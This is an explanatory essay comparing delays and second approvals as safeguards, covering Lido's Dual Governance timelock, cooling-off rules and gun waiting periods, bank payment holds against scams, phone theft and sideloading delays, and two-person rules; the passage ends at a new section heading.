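Compound protects depositors' ability to withdraw even in emergencies. Its token holders appoint a "pause guardian" that can suspend new deposits, borrowing and some other functions if someone discovers a flaw. The guardian cannot stop depositors from withdrawing or borrowers from repaying. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* gives the chance to leave as the reason for having a timelock.

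Two days is long enough to leave Compound, where a withdrawal takes a single transaction, unless borrowers have taken all the cash. To protect depositors, a delay has to cover the time they need to notice a change and decide whether to leave, plus the time it takes to withdraw. Suppose a service has a two-day timelock but returns deposits ten days after a request. A depositor who asks to leave as soon as a harmful change is queued will still have eight days to wait when it takes effect. If the change redirects withdrawals to a thief, the early request doesn't help. Designers of rollups, networks that process transactions separately and settle them on Ethereum, face the same problem, because some rollups make users wait about a week to withdraw.

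A longer fixed delay would solve this but would hold up good changes as well as bad ones. In 2021 Compound's timelock delayed the fix for a bug that was paying out too many rewards. A service that takes months to return deposits would be almost impossible to run with a fixed delay that covered the whole exit.

### Lido lets objectors lengthen the wait

Lido faces this problem on a large scale. Ethereum depends on computers called validators, whose operators stake ether, the network's currency, as security for good behaviour. Lido pools ether from many people, passes it to validator operators and gives each depositor a token, stETH, that represents the deposit. In mid-2026 it held 21.18 per cent of all staked ether, according to Lido's *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report*.

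People who hold ether through Lido bear the risk of changes to its code, but holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on those changes. A small share of LDO can be enough to pass one. The vote that introduced the mechanism described below passed with 5.35 per cent of all LDO in favour and almost none against. Ethereum limits how fast validators can leave, and Lido's *Dual Governance 101* says withdrawals can take weeks or months when the queue is long. In that time, hostile LDO holders could vote to change the address that receives the withdrawn ether.

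Lido's Dual Governance keeps the ordinary wait short and lets stETH holders extend it. After LDO holders approve a change, it waits three days, plus one more as a technical buffer. During that time, stETH holders who object can lock their tokens in an escrow contract, and the wait gets longer as more tokens are locked. The tokens keep earning rewards, and holders can take them back after five hours.

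sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), a team whose members mostly use online names, give the formula in *Dual Governance mechanism design*. If R is the percentage of all stETH in escrow, then for values between 1 and 10 the wait in days is

L = 5 + (R − 1) / (10 − 1) × (45 − 5).

At 4 per cent, this gives 5 + 3/9 × 40, or about 18.3 days. Between the two thresholds, each extra percentage point adds about 4.4 days.

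| Share of stETH in escrow | Wait, counted from when objectors pass 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| Under 1 per cent | No extension |
| 1 per cent | 5 days |
| 2 per cent | 9.4 days |
| 4 per cent | 18.3 days |
| 7 per cent | 31.7 days |
| 10 per cent or more | 45 days |

The formula dates from April 2024, more than a year before the launch. Lido's *Dual Governance*, a later note on the settings, keeps the same thresholds and durations. Lido's guides for the public still describe the wait as growing in proportion to the opposition.

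When the wait runs out, LDO holders can neither submit nor execute changes for a final phase of up to three days. This phase gives stETH holders notice that the block is about to end, and if enough of them join the escrow, the longer wait resumes. With opposition steady at 4 per cent, a change would therefore become executable about 21 days after objectors passed the first threshold. Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software by mathematical proof, proved an upper limit on the delay when objectors do not go on to leave, which is a little over 48 days with the settings above.

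LDO holders can end the dispute earlier by cancelling all pending changes, which is the only thing they can execute during the wait. If they don't, a five-hour period follows in which they can make the changes even if more than 1 per cent of stETH is still in escrow. Without this period, a single large holder could block every change for ever by keeping 1 per cent of the tokens in escrow.

### Leaving before the change

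Under Lido's specification, objectors can force a mass exit, which the designers call a "rage quit", once more than 10 per cent of stETH is in escrow and more than 45 days have passed since they crossed the first threshold. Until both conditions hold, people can still change their minds and take their tokens back. Some of Lido's guides imply that the exit begins as soon as 10 per cent is in escrow.

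Once the exit begins, nobody can join or leave the group. The escrow contract exchanges its tokens for ether, and LDO holders cannot execute any change until the whole batch has been withdrawn and seven more days have passed. The delay therefore depends on the length of the queue, which nobody has to guess in advance. Meanwhile, a new escrow opens for remaining stETH holders who want to object.

People who leave must wait at least 60 days for their ether, which is held in a contract that LDO holders cannot alter. The wait grows by 15 days with each consecutive mass exit, up to a maximum of 180 days. This discourages anyone from staging repeated exits to paralyse Lido, but it also makes people fleeing a real attack wait for their ether.

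One of the designers explained on Lido's forum that it had been a mistake to call stETH holders' power a veto, because they cannot force LDO holders to drop a change. They can only delay it until those who object have left.

### The first four days

The 45-day maximum does not help objectors who miss the first deadline. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns that if less than 1 per cent of stETH reaches the escrow in time, the change takes effect even while its opponents are waiting to withdraw. Runtime Verification put Lido's deposits at $33 billion when it reviewed the design, so 1 per cent would be $330 million. Opponents would have to notice the change, understand it and lock up that much within about four days.

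Lido commissioned outside research on whether stETH holders could extend the wait. CollectifDAO simulated holders who reacted at different speeds. The chance of an extension fell sharply when the threshold was above 1.5 per cent, while a threshold below 0.75 per cent would have let many more wallets work together to obstruct governance. The 1 per cent setting lies between the two. 20squares used game theory and found that the design mostly works against plainly malicious changes, but was less sure about changes whose effects are unclear. This is a serious limitation because an attacker would have good reason to make a harmful change look technical and dull.

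Both teams had to assume how fast people would react, and according to Lido's note, the analysis is impossible without such an assumption. Some holders cannot act quickly. Anyone who keeps stETH on a centralised exchange must first move it to a personal wallet, and people who have lent their tokens or put them into other smart contracts must first retrieve them.

Holders who spot a malicious change early may also join the withdrawal queue instead of objecting, which leaves fewer tokens available to reach the threshold. Lido reduces this conflict between leaving and objecting by letting people put their withdrawal receipts in escrow. They then count as objectors without losing their place in the queue, but they face the 60-day lock if a mass exit follows while their receipts are in escrow.

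The design has also needed emergency committees. Lido can pause withdrawals if someone finds a flaw, but a pause during a mass exit would cause a deadlock, because objectors could not leave until LDO holders approved a repair, and LDO holders could not execute it until the objectors had left. A "tiebreaker" committee can then execute the pending change. Another committee can switch Dual Governance off altogether if five of its seven members sign, so depositors have to trust those members too. The second committee's powers were due to expire in June 2026. Lido's forum thread *LIP-28 Dual Governance* includes a proposal to extend them for a year, partly because AI tools were helping people find more flaws in contracts that auditors had already approved. All seven members agreed to stay on. Lido's *Security Disclosures* lists a moderate weakness in Dual Governance, published on 21 July 2025,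 the month the mechanism went live.

Objectors do not appear to have triggered the longer wait since then. The forum thread, which continues into 2026, contains no mention of them reaching 1 per cent. LDO holders were still voting on ordinary business in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lido DAO Vote #207 Puts Lido Lend Adoption Before Members*.

Lido argues that Dual Governance can prevent attacks without ever being triggered. That is plausible, because anyone who buys LDO to seize the deposits must now expect many depositors to leave first. But the 17 quiet months could also mean that nobody was planning an attack, and they don't show how quickly stETH holders would gather 1 per cent of the supply if they had to.

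## Cooling-off and waiting periods for personal decisions

Cooling-off periods protect people from their own decisions, rather than from other people's as Lido's longer wait does. They either require a wait beforehand or give a right to cancel afterwards.

Maine's 2024 gun law makes nearly every buyer wait 72 hours before taking the gun from the seller, even after passing a background check. The US Federal Trade Commission's doorstep-selling rule instead gives buyers three days to cancel a purchase of $25 or more made at home. The threshold is $130 at temporary sales locations, according to Good Morning America.

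In 1968, while writing a law on consumer loans, Congress replaced a waiting period before signing with a right to cancel afterward. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, explains that the House version required lenders to disclose their terms at least three days before a borrower put up a home as security. The final law let borrowers sign immediately and cancel within three business days. The committee that made the change gave no reason for it.

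Bank staff can examine a suspicious payment while the bank holds it, but under Maine's law and the FTC's rule, the only person reviewing the decision is the one who made it.

### Why a few days might change a choice

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, point out that anger and suicidal impulses usually pass. They cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10 per cent after the local American football team loses a game it was expected to win. A waiting period may outlast these feelings or the opportunity to use a gun, and it may deter someone who wants one only for the moment.

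A seller's pressure also ends when the seller leaves. Witnesses at the FTC's hearings on doorstep selling said that householders can't walk out on a salesman the way shoppers can walk out of a store. Some people signed just to get him out of the house. A Chicago newspaper columnist said that no housewife would agree to spend $450 on pots and pans, but that a salesman could get her to sign by talking about a few dollars a week and wearing her down. Once he has gone, she can add up the payments, compare prices and ask someone else's opinion.

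### Handgun waiting periods and deaths

Luca and colleagues compared US states that introduced or dropped handgun waiting periods between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not. Forty-four states, counting Washington, D.C., had one at some point, typically of two to seven days. Suppose gun homicides fell from 100 to 75 in states that adopted a wait, and from 100 to 90 elsewhere over the same years. The method credits the wait with the difference between 90 and 75, a fall of about 17 per cent. The full model is

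r = α + λ + βW + γB + δX + ε.

Here r is the natural logarithm of the death rate in a given state and year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period that year and 0 if not, and B is coded the same way for background checks. The term α covers lasting differences between states, and λ covers nationwide changes from year to year. X is other influences such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age, and ε is the unexplained variation. The coefficient β is the effect of the waiting period, and a value of about −0.19 corresponds to a 17 per cent fall in the death rate.

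By one estimate, waiting periods for gun purchases reduced gun homicides by about 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent, or 22 to 35 a year.

A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may already have been getting safer, so Luca and colleagues also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because of this law. Gun homicides again fell by 17 per cent, and gun suicides by 6 per cent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people did not seem to be switching weapons.

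The Brady wait gave police time to check buyers' backgrounds, so some of the lives saved may be due to the checks. The model can separate the two effects because some states had instant checks and no wait, but it cannot account for everything else that changed in those years, such as policing or drug use. The suicide result was less certain, because it did not hold when the model allowed each state its own long-term trend, and some versions suggested that people had partly switched to other methods.

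Other research supports the effect on suicide more than the effect on homicide. A study in *The Economic Journal* covering 1990 to 2013, which includes the Brady years, found substantially fewer gun suicides, no matching rise in other suicides, and no effect on homicides, according to a summary by the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) reports a study that associated waiting periods with a 13 per cent lower gun suicide rate.

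In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12 per cent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. An earlier draft by Compta and Hadah (2025) estimated a reduction of 0.5 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant. The size of the estimated effect seems to depend a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

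Arnold and Priestley's 2025 study, described in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found a smaller drop of about 5 per cent in gun suicides and 2 per cent in all suicides. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. We would expect this if the delay itself prevented deaths, because people closer to the border could cross it to get a gun sooner.

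In January 2026 the research organisation RAND published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of US gun laws, which draws on 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND found "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and "limited" evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. RAND's highest rating is "supportive". The ratings grade the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so the lower rating for gun homicides, which a wait for a gun should affect most directly, does not mean that the effect on them is smaller.

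A waiting period also does not delay access to guns that people already own. According to RAND (2026), 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with household gun ownership.

### Cancellation rights that few buyers use

In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 US businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Most were home improvement contractors and the rest were gyms. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35 per cent said nobody ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said fewer than 1 per cent of customers did. Only 3 per cent reported a cancellation rate of 10 per cent or more.

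Sellers who also mentioned the right to cancel aloud were more likely to report cancellations. Among those who gave only the written notice, 53 per cent said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned it. One seller who didn't mention it explained, "We try not to bring it up because psychologically you may induce a cancellation." But sellers chose whether to mention the right, and one said he did so when a customer was hesitating. Hesitant customers may be more likely to cancel anyway. Few sellers were willing to take part in the survey, and it relied on their memories.

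Earlier research gave similar results. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC included many who had bought something covered by the doorstep rule, but none had used the rule to cancel. Four-fifths of the buyers said they had heard about the right before agreeing to buy, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. About as many received the goods after the three days had ended, too late to cancel if they were disappointed.

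Most of those buyers were happy with what they had bought, and a right to cancel could be useful even if few people needed it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers might be offering better deals because customers can back out, though the right might equally be doing no good. In his 2014 article, he doubted that such a rarely used right would deter bad sellers.

Complaints to Michigan's consumer council are more telling, because they came from people who were unhappy. Michigan already had a cooling-off law, but only seven of the 68 complaints about doorstep sales came from buyers who had asked the seller to cancel within three business days.

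### What happens if the person does nothing

A right to cancel treats silence as consent, because the sale stands unless the buyer objects. To cancel, the buyer has to know about the right, admit to a mistake and send a notice before the deadline. In the 1981 survey, about a quarter of the dissatisfied buyers who took no action said they had not wanted to offend the salesperson. The pressure that led to the purchase can therefore continue after the salesperson has left.

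When gun purchases have a waiting period, a buyer who does nothing more doesn't get the gun. The buyer doesn't have to know why the law exists or make any effort to reconsider. Someone whose anger passes on the second day can choose not to go back, and someone who does go back may no longer be in danger.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of findings, though gun deaths and kitchen contracts are hard to compare. A waiting period could save many lives while changing the outcome of very few gun sales. If researchers judged it by how many buyers failed to collect their guns, it might look as useless as the cancellation rights Sovern studied.

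The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an Australian experiment, run as an online survey, in which two Deakin University researchers offered 759 consumers either a cooling-off period or a choice to opt in. According to Harrison, one of the researchers, people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when the alternative was better. About 30 per cent of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. The researchers suggest that people value things more once they own them and like to stay consistent with earlier choices. Because this was a survey, people might behave differently when making real purchases.

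### The cost to people who had already decided

Buyers who are sure can ignore a right to cancel, and more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said it had cost them nothing or very little. But a waiting period delays everyone, including people who have thought carefully and people with good reason to hurry.

*Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky, 2026), filed for the people challenging Maine's law, describes such cases. A woman whose stalker had come onto her property went to a gun shop because the police had suggested that she buy a gun. She passed the background check instantly, but the shop was closed on Sunday and Monday, so she could not collect the gun until Tuesday. Another challenger, who trains victims of domestic violence to use guns, says that they are in most danger just after leaving an abuser. A third needed a smaller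 gun because of a physical limitation, but she had owned guns for years, so making her wait did not keep her away from them.

These are the challengers' accounts, and nobody has counted how often a wait leaves people unable to defend themselves against an attack. RAND's review lists defensive gun use among the major gaps in the research. Some states reduce the risk with exceptions. Minnesota lets police waive the wait for a buyer who faces a threat, and Florida exempts people with a concealed-carry licence. Maine has neither exception, though state guidance says the law does not cover temporary loans or rentals.

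Federal judges disagree about whether the US Constitution allows waiting periods for gun purchases. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, they may not weigh a gun law's benefits against its burdens, so studies of lives saved count for little. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026), judges must first ask whether the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, covers the conduct at issue. If it does, the law must fit the country's history of gun regulation.

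In February 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the state's waiting period for gun purchases. He wrote that only legal reasoning that would "make Kafka blush" could find that a temporary ban on having a gun left the right to bear arms untouched. Later that year the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against New Mexico's seven-day wait. It held that a state imposing a fixed wait with no purpose beyond delay assumes that citizens cannot be trusted with their own rights. The challengers also argue that no state had a waiting period until the 1920s, and that the early ones gave officials time to check buyers. Over 90 per cent of background checks now finish within minutes.

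The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, took the opposite view in April 2026 and lifted the block on Maine's law. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72-Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026), the judges held that the Second Amendment protects having and carrying guns, while Maine's law regulates what happens before a buyer has one. They compared the wait to licensing rules that everyone must satisfy, and noted that federal law already allows a delay of the same length for a background check. Maine's legislature had passed the law mainly to prevent suicides, which at the time made up about 87 per cent of the state's gun deaths.

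In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal challenging Maine's three-day waiting period for gun purchases (WGAN, *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period*, 2026). Maine's law therefore remains in force, and the Tenth Circuit's ruling against New Mexico's seven-day wait also stands. Florida's attorney general conceded in June that the state's three-day wait was unconstitutional, but Colorado was still defending its wait in court in August (Knighton, *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*, 2026).

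## Payment holds against fraud

A payment hold keeps money in a customer's account while the bank checks whether a fraudster is behind the payment. Unlike a cooling-off period, a hold involves bank staff, whose help the customer may not want.

### Why speed helps a fraudster

Fraudsters can steal from an account without breaking into it by persuading its owner to send the money, for example by posing over the phone as a police officer, a tax official or the bank's own security team. British regulators call this authorised push payment fraud, and it cost UK consumers £460 million in 2023. In Singapore, transfers that victims made themselves accounted for 86 per cent of reported scams, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*. The bank has received a valid order from its own customer, as Evans and Patel explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations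 to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), and the money is soon gone.

Britain's Faster Payments system moves money between banks almost immediately. A scam victim's money often goes first to a mule account, which criminals use with or without the owner's knowledge. It can then move to a second mule account at another bank while the victim is still on the phone. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK payments regulator, found that receiving banks returned money worth only 16 per cent of the total value of claims. Victims take more than six months to report about 15 per cent of scams.

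Schwartau's condition P > D + R requires protection to last longer than detection and reaction combined. An instant payment gives a protection time of a few seconds, while detection can take months. A hold can extend protection to several days. It can also shorten detection, because the bank questions the customer before the money leaves.

### One payment through a UK hold

Suppose a man phones a woman, claims to work for her bank, and says that thieves are about to empty her savings. She sends £8,000 to a "safe account" that he has set up.

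The bank's software scores the payment for fraud risk as it comes in. The payee is new and the sum is large for this customer, so the score is high. One UK firm told Frontier Economics that it used 33 AI models against fraud, and that these picked out payments for staff to discuss with customers.

A high fraud-risk score does not by itself justify a long hold. Under UK regulations in force since 30 October 2024, the bank needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that the suspicion must rest on facts rather than speculation, though the bank need not be certain. An unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further, since honest customers make unusual payments too. The bank has stronger grounds if the name on the receiving account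 does not match the one the payer typed, or if police have linked the account to other scams. It can use the longer hold only if it has reasonable grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the payment order.

During the hold, the £8,000 stays in her account and earns any interest due, but she can't spend it. By the end of Friday the bank must tell her about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her. It may use the time only to contact her or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. Once it establishes that it should make the payment, it must do so, even if days remain in the hold.

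A bank can hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. The regulations added three business days to the one that banks already had. Because the extension is counted in business days rather than as 72 hours, a payment ordered on a Friday could be held until the following Thursday. If the delay makes the customer miss a credit card bill, the bank must cover the interest and charges, but it doesn't have to compensate the customer for a missed investment.

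When the delay window ends, the bank must either pay or refuse. Some firms asked the regulator what to do if they were still suspicious by then but had learned nothing new. The regulator replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The 2024 regulations therefore lengthened the delay window without giving banks any new power to refuse a payment.

Refusing a payment may not save the money, because the customer can try again through another bank. Firms raised this problem, and the final guidance confirms that the rules do not stop a bank from using the hold to talk the customer out of paying by any route.

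### Holds in other countries

| Rule or proposal | What starts the hold | Longest hold | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment regulations | A bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Fourth business day after the order | People making payments in sterling within the UK; larger businesses can agree to opt out | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore restriction order | Police judge that someone is likely to give money to a scammer | 30 days, renewable five times | That person's accounts, by default at seven major banks | In force since July 2025 |
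| US Rule 2165 | A brokerage firm suspects financial exploitation | 55 business days | Clients aged 65 and older | In force; proposal to allow 145 days |
| US Rule 2166 | A brokerage firm reasonably believes that fraud is under way | 10 business days | Customers of any age | Filed for approval in August 2026 |
| Indian central bank's plan | A transfer above 10,000 rupees to a new payee | One hour | Individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships | Discussion paper, April 2026 |

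In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) sets the rules on payment holds for brokerage firms. Its existing rule covers older clients, who may be about to withdraw their retirement savings. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed raising the limit on these holds from 55 business days to 145, or 29 weeks. It also suggested a shorter hold, which FINRA calls a "speed bump", of up to five business days for customers of any age. FINRA had doubled that limit to ten business days when it filed the rule with the SEC, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

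FINRA's reason for the longer limit is that complicated frauds take a long time to investigate. The American Securities Association, a trade group, supported short delays in its comments on the proposal but warned against letting temporary holds become months-long freezes (InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*). A long freeze could harm a client who needs the money for a house or a hospital bill.

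The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes holding every first payment above 10,000 rupees (about $108) for up to an hour, whether or not it looks suspicious, so that the sender can cancel it. The proposal followed a year in which people reported 2.8 million digital payment frauds, worth about 229 billion rupees ($2.5 billion). According to New Kerala's *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay on Large Digital Payments to Combat Fraud*, the bank argued that a lag "breaks the fraudster's psychological control". The Reserve Bank's paper also suggests a "kill switch" that customers could use to turn off their own digital payments.

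This is silent consent, and only the victim is watching. An hour might be long enough to escape a caller who says the police are on their way, because the victim can ring a relative or the real police. The delay would probably help much less against a supposed lover or investment adviser who has spent months gaining the victim's trust. The plan would also delay many honest payments, since the first payment to a plumber or landlord looks the same as the first payment to a thief. The Reserve Bank took comments until 8 May 2026, and the plan was not yet a rule.

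### Victims who insist

A hold is most useful when the customer will talk honestly to the bank. But many fraudsters prepare their victims for the bank's call. They may tell a victim that the bank's staff are under investigation, or that mentioning the payment will get a family member arrested. The victim then tells the bank that the money is for building work and that nobody has pressured them.

A longer wait does not solve this, because the fraudster can use the time too. While the bank tries to reach the customer, he can call back to rehearse the customer's answers or suggest another bank. Some UK firms have set up specialist teams that spend a long time with these customers, which they described to Frontier Economics as "breaking the spell".

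Other systems bring in a second person, whom the fraudster has not coached. The Indian paper suggests that people over 70 and people with disabilities might need a trusted person's approval for payments above 50,000 rupees, about $540. FINRA already encourages customers to name a trusted contact. A trusted person helps only if they are honest and answer the phone, and some of the people most at risk are isolated.

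In Singapore, the Protection from Scams Act lets the police order banks to stop a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) describes the people the law was meant for, who insist they are not being scammed despite the evidence. One 64-year-old woman gave S$400,000 to a man she believed was her lover. The police consider whether the person has already sent money to the scammer and is still in touch with them, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

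The order makes all of a person's spending subject to police approval. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*).

The police have rarely used this power. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports 12 orders issued by 15 February 2026. Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they judged the person no longer likely to pay the scammer. The other two had reached the legal limit of five renewals, about six months in all, so they ended whether or not the danger had passed.

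Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. A member of parliament asked whether banks could instead set spending limits or let regular bills go through, so that victims would not have to apply for each withdrawal. The minister replied that this would require significant changes to the banks' systems and was not a priority. Requiring an application for each withdrawal may be tolerable with 12 people, but it would be hard to defend if thousands were affected.

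### What the holds have achieved

Britain introduced its longer holds in the same month as a rule that makes banks refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the following year, the value of scam payments sent over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. Frontier Economics attributes at least part of the fall to the refund rule, because the biggest drops came at firms that had the highest fraud rates before the rule.

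Nobody can say how much the holds contributed. Of the 23 firms that described their anti-fraud work to Frontier Economics, eight said they had added holds or pauses for high-risk payments. Six of the eight had not belonged to an earlier voluntary code under which many big banks refunded victims. This suggests that firms became keener to delay payments once they had to pay for the fraud, though the sample is small and the firms were reporting on themselves.

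Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which neither the refund rule nor the longer hold covers. Scams involving these payments rose by about 8,700 cases a year, and Frontier Economics thinks the refund rule may have caused part of the increase.

The burden on honest customers is just as uncertain. The Financial Conduct Authority told banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether it eventually went through. But when Frontier Economics asked firms in 2025 and 2026, it got no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. There are also no good figures on how many customers abandoned a payment during a hold.

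The best available number is a forecast made before the law took effect. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the committee that checks the British government's cost estimates, reports that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments, or 0.04 to 0.24 per cent of all payments, would raise a potential fraud alert. An earlier version gave 16 to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. The Treasury valued the net benefit at £87.7 million, nearly all of it money that banks would save on refunds.

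In 2023 customers were making about 40,000 scam payments a month, or 480,000 a year. If the forecast covers one year, at least four in five alerts would concern honest payments, even if every scam payment raised an alert. Banks can clear many alerts without a hold, so the share of held payments that are honest could be much lower. The committee rated the plan for measuring the law's effects as weak, and the missing figures support that rating.

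Firms told Frontier Economics about problems with payment holds. One said it was freezing more payments than ever, and another worried about businesses that couldn't pay their staff. A third said it had held more payments at first but had since become quicker at resolving them and was stopping fewer genuine ones. The ombudsman who handles complaints against banks reported receiving relatively few about delays.

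Fraud fell more in Singapore, but the cause is no clearer. Scam cases dropped from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, and losses from S$1.1 billion to S$913 million. Losses fell by another 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), which credits many measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. Twelve restriction orders are too few to explain a fall of that size. At least 131 victims in 2025 bought gold bars and handed them to scammers (The Star, *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025*, 2026). A bank looking for suspicious payees may see only a payment to a gold dealer.

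### Delays on phones

A phone can now give a thief access to its owner's bank accounts, and phone software makers have added delays of their own. Apple's delay is meant for cases where a thief watches someone type a passcode and then steals the phone. With the passcode alone, the thief could change the owner's Apple account password and lock the owner out.

Stolen Device Protection delays changes to the account password or the passcode in case a thief has the phone. The user must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and then pass a second check, according to Apple (2025). The hour gives the owner time to find another device and mark the phone as lost. Seeing saved passwords involves no wait, but it requires a face or fingerprint check, and the passcode can't be used instead.

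A robber who forces the owner to unlock the phone could pass the first check, but he would need the owner's face or finger again an hour later. As with a vault time lock, he would have to hold the owner captive until then. Six Colors (2026), a site about Apple products, also mentions thieves who drug their victims. According to the site, turning the protection off also requires waiting out the delay, just as shortening Compound's timelock requires waiting out the existing one.

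By default, the hour's wait does not apply in familiar places, which Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* says typically include home, work and other places where the owner often uses the phone. This spares most owners the wait, but it doesn't protect against a thief at the office or a violent partner at home. Owners can apply the delay everywhere. They also can't use a passcode instead if the phone can't read their face or fingerprint.

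The feature was optional when Apple launched it in 2024. Apple turned it on by default with iOS 26.4 in 2026, then extended the default to phones managed by employers, according to 9to5Mac. The default matters because the protection must be on before a theft, and few people think about it until afterwards.

Google's delay is closer to a payment hold, since it protects people from a caller who is telling them what to do. Scammers persuade victims to install a harmful app from outside the official store, often staying on the phone to guide them past each warning. In August 2026 Google began rolling out a 24-hour wait for installing apps from developers whose identity it has not verified (TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026)). The user turns on developer mode, restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms the choice.

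The restart is meant to cut off a scammer who is watching the screen or talking the victim through the steps. The day's wait is meant to outlast the victim's panic. Android Developers Blog (2026) lists the threats that callers use to create urgency, such as financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a loved one. Google told Android Authority that it had worked with experienced users to find a delay that would annoy them without driving them away, so the length reflects what those users would tolerate as well as how long a scam call lasts.

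The wait happens only once, so a later scammer will find the setting already on. Beebom Gadgets points out that people can also skip it by installing apps from a computer with Android's developer tool. A patient scammer could talk a victim through that or call back the next day. Scammers who call hundreds of people may not bother, but Google's wait is too new for anyone to have measured this.

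## Two-person rules

A scammer can wait out a fixed delay by keeping one victim persuaded. Under a two-person rule, he also has to deceive or coerce a second person.

A two-person rule requires a second person's approval but sets no fixed wait, so the delay depends on how long it takes to find and persuade that person. This may take seconds if both people are in the same room, or a week if the only other authorised person is on holiday.

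### How the second person takes part

US rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, at controls too far apart for one person to reach both.

Banks call their version dual control. One clerk enters a large transfer, and another clerk with a separate login releases it. The second clerk usually sees the finished request but not the phone call or email that led to it. A forged invoice that fooled the first clerk may also fool the second.

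A multisig is a blockchain account that acts only when a set number of its key holders have signed, such as two of five. The signers may live in different countries and sign days apart. Unlike the missile officers, they don't watch each other work, and each relies on a screen to show what the transaction will do.

### When both people make the same mistake

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same bad request with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Out of 10,000 bad requests, one approver would let through about 100 and the pair would let through about one.

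Now suppose that half of each person's errors come from a shared cause, such as a screen that shows both of them the wrong details. The shared cause misleads both people 0.5 per cent of the time, and their separate errors coincide only about another 0.0025 per cent of the time. The pair now lets through 50 bad requests instead of one.

If p is each person's error rate and s is the share of errors with a common cause, the chance that both err is approximately

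sp + ((1 − s)p)².

| Share of errors with a common cause | Chance that both err, if each errs 1 per cent of the time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.11 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 per cent |
| All | 1 per cent |

A third approver who looks at the same faulty screen hardly helps, because the 0.5 per cent remains. Adding approvers also blocks more good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 1 per cent of good requests, two independent approvers will block about 2 per cent.

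Attackers stole $1.46 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025 by compromising the signing page that all of its multisig signers used, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

### Nurses who check together

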